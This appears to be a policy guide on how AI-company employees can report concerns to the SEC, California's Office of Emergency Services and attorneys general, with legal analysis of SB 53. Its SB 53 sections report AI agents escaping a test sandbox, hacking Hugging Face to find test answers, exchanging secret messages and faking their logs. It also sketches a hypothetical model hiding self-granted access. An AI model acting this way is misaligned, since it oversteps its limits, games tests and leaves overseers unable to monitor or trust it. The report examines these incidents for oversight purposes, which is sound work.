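The Vox stories almost certainly caused most of this. The memo followed within a week and addressed exactly what Vox had described. The best evidence to the contrary is that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that a team had noticed the equity provision about a month earlier, after it had been in place since 2019, so the company might have corrected the template for future leavers anyway. But that same spring its representatives were still telling people to sign within seven days or risk their equity, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have written to hundreds of former staff without the publicity.

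No government was involved in the reversal, and no authority could hold OpenAI to it. Former staff had only a promise from the company that had written the original terms.

### How to file a tip with the SEC

A complaint to the SEC offered the possibility of a binding order. An employee who wants to make one goes through these steps:

1. She writes down what she knows about a possible violation of federal securities law. Under the SEC's rules she becomes a whistleblower only when she gives the agency information in writing, so a phone call is not enough.
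2. She sends it through the SEC's online portal, or by fax or post. If her complaint is about a contract, she can send the contract itself as a tip.
3. If she wants a reward, she files a form called a TCR (for tips, complaints and referrals) within 30 days. She may leave out her name, but she then needs a lawyer to submit the tip for her if she wants to remain eligible.
4. SEC staff decide whether to investigate, usually without telling the public.

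An employee should send the SEC her tip before her employer has a chance to punish her. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, protects only people who had already reported to the agency in writing when the retaliation happened. The Supreme Court settled in 2018 that reporting to a manager does not count. An employee who tells her manager that the company is misleading investors, and loses her job that afternoon, can therefore sue under Dodd-Frank for reinstatement and double back pay only if she had already written to the SEC. She is free to write to the SEC and her manager on the same day.

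*OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) reports that Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI complaint, called an anonymous filing with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the safest way to report safety concerns about AI. Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers for a living, and Luskin worked there. Kohn's advice is plausible if he meant safest for the person reporting, but whether either agency can do anything about an unsafe model is a separate question.

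### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

Under Rule 21F-17, nobody may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. The SEC reads the rule broadly:

- The company does not have to succeed in silencing anyone.
- A contract can break the rule even if another clause allows reports to the SEC. The games company Activision Blizzard had such a clause, but it also required former staff to notify the company when an agency asked them for information.
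- A company may not make people give up the reward they could earn from the SEC, even if it leaves them free to report.
- Training materials, codes of conduct and compliance manuals count as well as contracts.

Only the SEC can enforce the rule. An employee whose contract violates it cannot sue under it, even if the agency declines to act.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2024, but the rule applies to any "person", which in securities law includes companies. In September 2023, before OpenAI insiders complained, the SEC settled with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska whose exit agreements made some staff waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC (2023) quoted one of its regional directors as saying that both private and public companies had to comply. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower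 Protection Rule* called it the first case of this kind against a private company.

A company with enough money could still contest the rule. A commentator in the National Law Review noted that the underlying statute expressly prohibits only retaliation by employers and does not directly prohibit impeding communication with the SEC, so the agency has arguably gone further than Congress did. Most companies have settled instead, often for much less than litigation would cost.

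The rule protects a much narrower kind of speech than Vox wrote about. It does not stop a company from paying someone never to criticise it in a newspaper, as long as she can still talk to the SEC. It also does not cover talking to an AI safety institute about a dangerous model, unless the same facts suggest a securities violation.

### What the whistleblowers alleged and asked for

The complaint itself is confidential, but a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, described it. The whistleblowers had attached OpenAI agreements as exhibits. In Luskin's account, the letter listed four faults:

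- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to waive the compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

OpenAI's May memo had dealt with only part of this. Press accounts of the memo describe promises about equity, non-disparagement and non-solicitation (which usually means not recruiting former colleagues), but do not mention the consent requirement or the waiver of rewards. A former employee who had read the memo would have known that she could criticise OpenAI in public, but might still have thought she needed its permission to go to a regulator.

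The whistleblowers asked the commissioners to approve an investigation immediately and to check whether the company's own corrections complied with the rule. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, they also wanted the SEC to make OpenAI produce every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, including those with investors, and to fine it for each improper one. Luskin adds that they wanted OpenAI to tell all current and former employees that the unlawful terms were void. They sought penalties even if the company had already fixed the problem.

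Of these requests, notifying staff would probably have done the most for AI safety, more than fining the company, because hundreds of people with inside knowledge would have learned that they may talk to a federal agency.

### The letter reaches Congress and the press

The letter became public within two weeks, when the Washington Post reported on it on 13 July. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the whistleblowers had given a copy to the office of Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Luskin says the Post got its documents from a congressional source. Grassley's office then gave the letter to other news agencies, along with a statement that OpenAI's policies "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers.

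It is unclear whether the whistleblowers wanted the letter to become public. Publicity would have helped their request for wider notice to staff. It also revealed to OpenAI that someone had complained and roughly what about, but not who had done so.

Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman and asked for answers by 15 August to three questions:

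- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could he have the new versions?
- How many requests had it received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed them?
- How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

The question about employees' requests bore directly on the complaint, because any request would suggest that staff thought they needed permission. The question about investigations was a way around the SEC's secrecy, since a company that knows it is under investigation can generally tell Congress. But Grassley's party was then in the minority, and his letter did not compel an answer. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline or what it said.

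### Why the SEC's silence proves little

When reporters asked about the letter, the SEC said it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. It generally does not comment on whether an investigation exists either.

An earlier SEC investigation of OpenAI went unreported until people familiar with it spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. In December the SEC sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of an investigation into whether the company had misled investors, according to ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, which summarises the Journal's report. The SEC could also have investigated the exit agreements without the public knowing.

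The SEC had not published a result by late May 2026. Its list of cases under Rule 21F-17, last reviewed in April 2025, does not include OpenAI. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that the settlement with the shoe retailer Foot Locker on 22 May 2026 was the first of its kind since January 2025. Together, these sources rule out a published settlement with OpenAI over the exit agreements in the nearly 23 months after the letter. They would not reveal an investigation that the SEC had closed without an announcement or one that was still open.

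Those 23 months are also weaker evidence than they seem. Debevoise dates the SEC's first contact with Foot Locker to June 2024, so that case took about as long even though it was much simpler than OpenAI's. The SEC can move faster, though. Monolith was still using its agreements in early March 2023 and had settled by 8 September.

Changes at the SEC make it more likely that the complaint will end without public action. Gensler, the chair who received the letter, left in January 2025, and his successor, Paul Atkins, did not announce a settlement of this kind for more than a year. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) reports that the SEC has been bringing fewer cases and paying far fewer rewards, although it still enforces this rule because violations are easy to prove. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to stress the remaining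 risk, but the Foot Locker settlement suggests that the SEC will still bring cases of the kind described in the OpenAI complaint.

### What a fine might have been

Settlements under the rule vary widely.

| Company | Settled | Penalty | Agreements or signers | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith Resources | September 2023 | $225,000 | 22 former employees | About $10,200 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | January 2024 | $18 million | At least 362 clients | Up to about $49,700 |
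| Seven public companies | September 2024 | $19,500 to $1,386,000 per company | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Two Sigma | January 2025 | $90 million, including unrelated failings | Not compared here | Not comparable |
| Foot Locker | May 2026 | $148,000 | About 148 former employees | $1,000 |

The J.P. Morgan case involved agreements with clients rather than staff. JD Supra explains that the firm had asked clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release. HR Law Watch's *SEC Announces Settlements with Seven Public Companies* (2024) notes that, in the seven cases of September 2024, the SEC did not find that any company had tried to enforce its terms. Their penalties still totaled more than $3 million. The National Law Review reports that the penalty for Two Sigma, an investment manager, also covered the firm's failure to fix known weaknesses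 in its investment models, so the amount is a poor guide to penalties for exit agreements alone.

If 300 former OpenAI employees had signed (an invented number, but one that fits the "hundreds" critics mention), the fine would have been $300,000 at Foot Locker's rate, about $3.1 million at Monolith's, and about $14.9 million at J.P. Morgan's. Vox reported that OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so even the largest of these fines would have been less than 0.02 per cent of its value.

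The size of the fine also matters to the whistleblower, because the SEC pays rewards of 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. A fine the size of Foot Locker's, which was for interfering with such rewards, would earn the whistleblower nothing.

OpenAI's correction in May 2024 would not necessarily have protected it from a fine. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), Foot Locker began removing its waiver in March 2024, before the agency contacted it, but some of its forms still had the clause until June. The SEC knew of nobody the clause had deterred and took the company's cooperation into account, but still fined it.

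An order would have given former staff more lasting protection than the memo. Foot Locker had to promise not to break the rule again, and Monolith's penalty reflected that it had told former employees they could still collect rewards. A similar order against OpenAI could have led to clear notices about the SEC, which would have helped with securities complaints but not much with other kinds.

### Can the SEC do anything about an unsafe model?

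The SEC has no power to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and no reason to employ people who could judge this. If an engineer reports that a model helps users make a pathogen, the SEC can investigate whether the company misled investors about this, but it cannot order the company to withdraw the model.

The Two Sigma case shows that a technical weakness can fall within the SEC's remit. The firm knew about flaws in its investment models and left them in place. The SEC only had to judge whether the firm had met its duties to the clients whose money depended on the models, not whether the models were good for society. An AI company's duties to investors are different, but the same kind of evidence could matter, namely a document in which staff describe a flaw and a public statement that implies there is none.

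OpenAI reportedly submitted a draft filing for a share offering in June 2026, which would give the SEC more such statements to examine. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a registration statement. SEC staff can review a draft confidentially before the public sees it. Once the shares are on the market, the company must keep publishing reports, and investors can sue over important falsehoods in the registration statement.

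The SEC already has authority over what OpenAI tells investors, which was the subject of its December 2023 subpoena. The filing would require the company to put more in writing and make it easier for an employee to check. If the filing says that OpenAI monitors its newest models throughout testing, and an engineer knows that it does not, her safety concern also involves a possible securities violation. She can report it in writing to the SEC, with Dodd-Frank protection and a chance of a reward. Her tip could also arrive while SEC staff are reviewing the draft, when the agency has the most influence over the text.

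One obstacle is that the falsehood has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it, and investors may not care much about a danger that falls mostly on other people. Another is that OpenAI could solve its legal problem by admitting the danger. If the filing says plainly that models may escape the company's control and cause serious harm, investors have been warned, and the SEC would have little reason to object. That would tell the public something but wouldn't make the model any safer.

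A listed company must also have procedures for getting important information to the people who write its reports. In 2023 Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that it lacked such procedures for complaints of workplace misconduct and had broken Rule 21F-17. A listed OpenAI that kept its safety researchers' complaints from the staff who draft its reports might face a similar charge. That charge would penalise the failure to pass on warnings, but managers could still choose to ignore them.

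### Grading the two routes

The Vox stories had the larger effect, but OpenAI changed its agreements itself, without state action, and none of the five steps describes a company acting on its own. If the aim was to let former staff speak, publicity achieved most of it in six days, without a lawyer or a regulator. The stories do not appear to have led to any government order, and Grassley's letter does not cite them.

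The SEC complaint drew attention through Grassley. It may also have led to a formal inquiry that was not made public, but by May 2026 it had not visibly constrained OpenAI. Grassley's bill would create new law if Congress passed it, and his interest in OpenAI's agreements probably contributed to it. But he had been criticising gag clauses for more than a decade, and his letter also cited an open letter by AI staff and a Washington Post report on rushed safety tests of GPT-4o, so the complaint was at most part of the reason for the bill.

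It is unclear whether Grassley was responding to a confidential report or to publicity. The whistleblowers gave his office the letter, which is some evidence that this prompted him, but his staff's first recorded call to OpenAI came six days after the Post's story. He might have called anyway, given his record, but the story made it easier for him to press the company in public.

The order of events also makes the comparison unfair. By July OpenAI had withdrawn its most alarming terms, which made the case less urgent for the SEC and left the whistleblowers with narrower complaints about consent and rewards. The publicity in May may also have helped them by showing other insiders that the terms were unusual and prompting them to collect documents. A fairer test would need a similar company whose staff went to the SEC first and said nothing publicly. If that company had taken as long to settle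 as Foot Locker did, its former staff would have waited about two years for an order, unless it had corrected the agreements as soon as the SEC contacted it.

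## Reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain accidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and cyberattacks. Anyone else, including a developer's own staff, may also report an accident, but only the developer must. Cal OES receives reports of the dangers themselves, whereas the SEC can deal with an AI danger only through what a company tells its investors.

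### Who reports, and how fast

The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, contains these rules:

- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it.
- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours, and it must tell whichever authority fits the case, such as the police.
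- A large frontier developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models inside the company. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.
- A member of the public may report a critical safety incident.

The summaries cover models that a company is already using but has not released, a stage that outsiders rarely see. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments instead had companies send summaries to Cal OES in confidence.

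An incident report has to include the date, a short description, whether the company was using the model internally, and the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. The company is therefore the first to judge whether the law applies. If it decides that an incident does not meet the definition, it sends no report, and Cal OES may never learn of the incident.

The 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, but the act does not define whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer may know about an incident weeks before an executive does. A company that monitors its models poorly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

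SB 53 does not require the engineer to report incidents, so the state cannot fine her for staying silent. Her employer can also decide that an incident does not count without asking her. If she disagrees, she can submit a report as a member of the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where both developers and members of the public can report confidentially. The act does not require the reporter's name. Section 1102.5 covers her report if she reasonably believes that the company's failure to report breaks the law.

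### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review reports from developers. It may review reports from the public but need not, so an engineer's report could in theory go unread. The incident-reporting section does not require Cal OES to tell her what it did with the information.

Cal OES may pass reports it receives to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, it must give strong weight to any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The attorney general has the same power to pass on reports, including those that covered employees make to his office.

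The agency's own strength is coordination. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center exchanges warnings with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and centres in other states. If a developer reported that its models had been breaking out of their test environment, the centre could warn the companies and water districts the models might reach.

The incident-reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, inspect a laboratory, order a company to stop a test or impose a fine. If a company breaks SB 53 by failing to report, the attorney general has to sue for the penalty. According to the committee's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

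Section 22757.13, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and the quarterly summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist who requests them can expect a refusal. But the exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", so it may not cover a report from the public about an event that turns out not to be one. Other exemptions might apply, but an engineer worried about this would be safer leaving out details that only she could know.

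Cal OES may also let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. The Super Intelligence Force's October 2026 mandate might become eligible if the force turned it into formal guidance, and companies might then report only to the federal government.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

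The act's definition has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

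Theft of weights is not reportable on its own. A model's escape that harms nobody isn't reportable either, unless the model also deceived its developer. According to the committee's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, which removed most near misses.

Deception is the only part of the definition that can apply before anyone has come to harm. Suppose a company is using a frontier model to maintain its servers, not testing it for deception, and the model alters its activity log to hide that it has given itself extra access. The company has to report this only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes. The act gives no figure for "materially", so a cautious company would report the episode, but another could defend not reporting it.

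### Does the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, a few days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

Nobody has reported a death or an injury, which rules out the provisions on model weights and on loss of control. The damage was also far below $1 billion, which leaves only the provision on deception.

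METR's independent report found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local (Pho, 2026). Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for getting around monitoring.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably does not apply. The text excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safety filters switched off, as they were here, invites a model to defeat whatever controls it meets, but the test was supposed to stay inside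 its environment.

Whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is less clear, and a court could reasonably decide either way. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the agents did both. If many agents can do this together without anyone telling them to, a much more damaging attack seems more likely than it did before. But Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and the models OpenAI sells have safety filters that the tested models lacked.

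Cal OES decided that the event did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, who runs its Homeland Security Division, told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not explain how his office had read the clause on deception, and no legislator asked him. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed in early August, before the hearing.

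The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the definition.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the law had "gaping holes". She said the state would have no right to hear about a very serious cyberattack if it did less than $1 billion in damage. She also said loss of control was reportable only if it could be expected to kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In fact, one injury is enough under the act, although that would not have helped in this case.

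Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a kill switch and annual outside audits. Wiener is running for Congress and has an interest in his earlier bill looking prescient. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, agreed that mandatory audits would have helped.

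A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

### Other incidents outside the law

OpenAI's disclosure was the first of several. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and that the models believed they were still in an exercise. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow said all of these disclosures were voluntary.

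One of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models, so that model could have caused serious harm without triggering a duty to report. Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the computing threshold for frontier models is too high.

In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

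Voluntary disclosure gave the public much more information than an SB 53 report would have, since Cal OES would have had to keep such a report confidential. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. But a company that discloses voluntarily decides what to leave out. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An insider who knew what managers had been told in May could have filled that gap.

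### How many reports has Cal OES received?

The number of reports submitted through the portal is not public. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but did not give a number. He also said that Cal OES can receive quarterly summaries from large developers, but did not say whether it had received any. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

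His answer could mean that the portal had received no reports, or that he thought even the number of reports was confidential. Either way, the office had been slow to prepare. More than seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing procedures for handling a report, and it had briefed developers on their duties only after the summer's incidents.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute does not require Cal OES to count the quarterly summaries. Reports from the public will appear only if Cal OES chose to review them. Because few companies are frontier developers, officials may have to keep the report vague to avoid identifying any of them.

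A total of zero could mean that no model did anything that met the definition in 2026, or that companies judged doubtful cases in their own favour. The summer's events suggest that the definition is at least part of the explanation, since there were several real break-ins that year and no known report.

### What governments did once the break-in was public

The Assembly hearing of 10 August came less than four weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, but Jacqui Irwin, who chaired it, said she had already scheduled it when the stories appeared. The break-in did change what legislators asked about. On the five-step scale, the hearing counts as attention.

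State attorneys general moved faster than Congress. In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded information from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the group's complaint that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) went further and announced a subpoena on 24 August. One issue was how late OpenAI had learned of the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it.

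California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He announced a formal investigation in early September and said he was watching the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law.

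On 30 September he served a subpoena that extended the inquiry to OpenAI's other cybersecurity incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expected its review of the logs to take months.

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or other common rights. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed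 signs that its agents had been escaping, while it assured the public that it tested under strict controls. Bonta counted 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI says it spends per day on computing for its log review. If each of the 17,000 or more automated actions that Hugging Face recorded counted, the total would exceed $42 million. The order would matter more than either sum because it would let a judge enforce safeguards that OpenAI has so far promised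 voluntarily.

For now the suit counts as a formal inquiry. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was not a public nuisance because it harmed one company. It could also argue that the Legislature already decided in SB 53 which AI incidents are the state's business. Bonta can answer that SB 53 covers reporting and does not permit companies to be careless.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Without a committee subpoena, the inquiry can draw attention to the matter but cannot compel OpenAI to respond. Mission Local wrote on 9 September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

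By the credit tests, publicity about the break-in fairly clearly prompted these actions, apart from the hearing. They came after the break-in became public, they concern the same subject, and officials cited the event by name. Without that publicity, 15 states would probably not have written to OpenAI about its test security in August. The publicity came from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from staff, and no known SB 53 report played a part.

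The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invites anyone with information about this or similar incidents to contact the office. An OpenAI employee could have done so between the subpoena and the lawsuit without the public learning of it. The press release also describes a September letter in which a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models. It attributes the letter to reports of safety incidents at several labs and to "warnings from insiders". Those warnings had some effect, although the letter shows only that officials were paying attention.

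### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework, even if no incident occurs. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation of this kind in February 2026, when it accused OpenAI days after the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. Its framework calls for special safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

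OpenAI said that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Calvin read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

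OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI published it alongside the release it was defending. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release and avoided most of the argument. It may have a legal defence, because the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

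The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. CBS News and Engadget describe the November lawsuit as being about the security of tests, not that release.

Working only from public documents, The Midas Project could show that a safeguard seemed to be missing, but not what OpenAI's staff believed about the model's autonomy when they approved it. An employee with the internal test results could have settled that question. The attorney general, who can sue, would have been the right recipient for those results, rather than Cal OES.

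### Proposals to change SB 53

On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*, a consultant's blog post, the company wanted the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation and to set stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. The request was a change of direction for OpenAI, which Goryachev says had opposed the law a year earlier. The committee's analysis from September 2025 lists trade groups among the opponents and does not name OpenAI, but Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) mentions the company's "concerns".

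Required monitoring could have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But Goryachev mentions no request to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the changes he describes, a company might monitor its models more closely and still have no duty to report what it found to the state.

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that by early October Newsom had signed an executive order on AI oversight and two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems. The order called for research into a kill switch. The article does not name the bills, and it is unclear whether either changes what a company must report. SB 813, an earlier proposal, would create a state commission on AI safety standards. The break-in cannot have prompted it, because the bill had already passed the Senate 31 to 7 when California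 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed it for a hearing on 1 July.

Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies have to report. The department has no such duty to review the four kinds of incident, so the Legislature would have to take up that question on its own initiative.

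## Taking a concern to an attorney general, the EU AI Office or an AI safety institute

SB 53's narrow list of incidents doesn't stop an employee from taking her warning to an authority other than Cal OES. She could go to a state attorney general, to the EU AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, or to one of the government institutes that test models. Five questions help her choose:

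- Does the law protect her from punishment if she reports there?
- Can the recipient force the company to hand over documents?
- Can it punish the company or stop what it is doing?
- Must it tell her what became of her report?
- Does it employ people who can judge a technical claim?

| Recipient | Protects the reporter? | Compels documents? | Punishes or stops a company? | Answers the reporter? | Technical staff? |
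|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York attorney general | Yes, for staff in New York, usually after telling the employer | Yes, by subpoena | Sues for penalties and court orders | No known duty | New unit, still hiring in November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Yes, if EU law governs her contract | Yes | Fines, and limits on a model's sale in the EU | Promises to within three to six months | 36 people, plus outside experts |
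| UK AISI | Only under strict conditions | No | No | No known duty | Yes |
| CAISI (US) | Probably, in California and New York | No | No, though its parent department can | No known duty | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Unclear | Unclear, but the FTC can | Unclear, but the FTC can | No known duty | Unclear |

For staff in Europe, the AI Office has the best answers. The two testing institutes have the expertise but almost no legal power.

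### New York asks AI workers for information

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to her office, according to *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026). Mondaq reports that she addressed the alert to the whole industry and directed workers to a secure, confidential portal. She cited cybersecurity, economic and wider safety risks, and did not say that an insider had already come forward.

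The portal is probably the one the New York attorney general's office has run since October 2019, which Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* described as the first in the country to take complaints entirely online. The office wanted complaints about industries it considered "opaque", and at the time it was thinking of cryptocurrency trading. *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* explains how to use it anonymously. The employee downloads Tor, a browser that hides her internet address, uploads her complaint and any files, and uses a unique code to exchange messages with the office. She should do this on a device that her employer does not manage.

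Section 740, New York's whistleblower law, covers independent contractors who carry out the employer's work and are not employers themselves, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025). A red-teamer on a six-month contract would probably qualify.

The duty to try telling the employer first can undermine the anonymity of a reporting portal. If an engineer raises a problem with her manager in March and a subpoena about it arrives in May, the manager can guess who wrote to the attorney general. The statute excuses her from this duty if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it. She could rely on that exception if several colleagues had already complained about the problem to her managers.

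A California employee could also report a violation through New York Attorney General Letitia James's portal, since California Labor Code section 1102.5 is not limited to California agencies. She would do better to report a danger that breaks no law to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, because section 1107.1 does not cover reports to other states' authorities.

### Which concerns New York can act on

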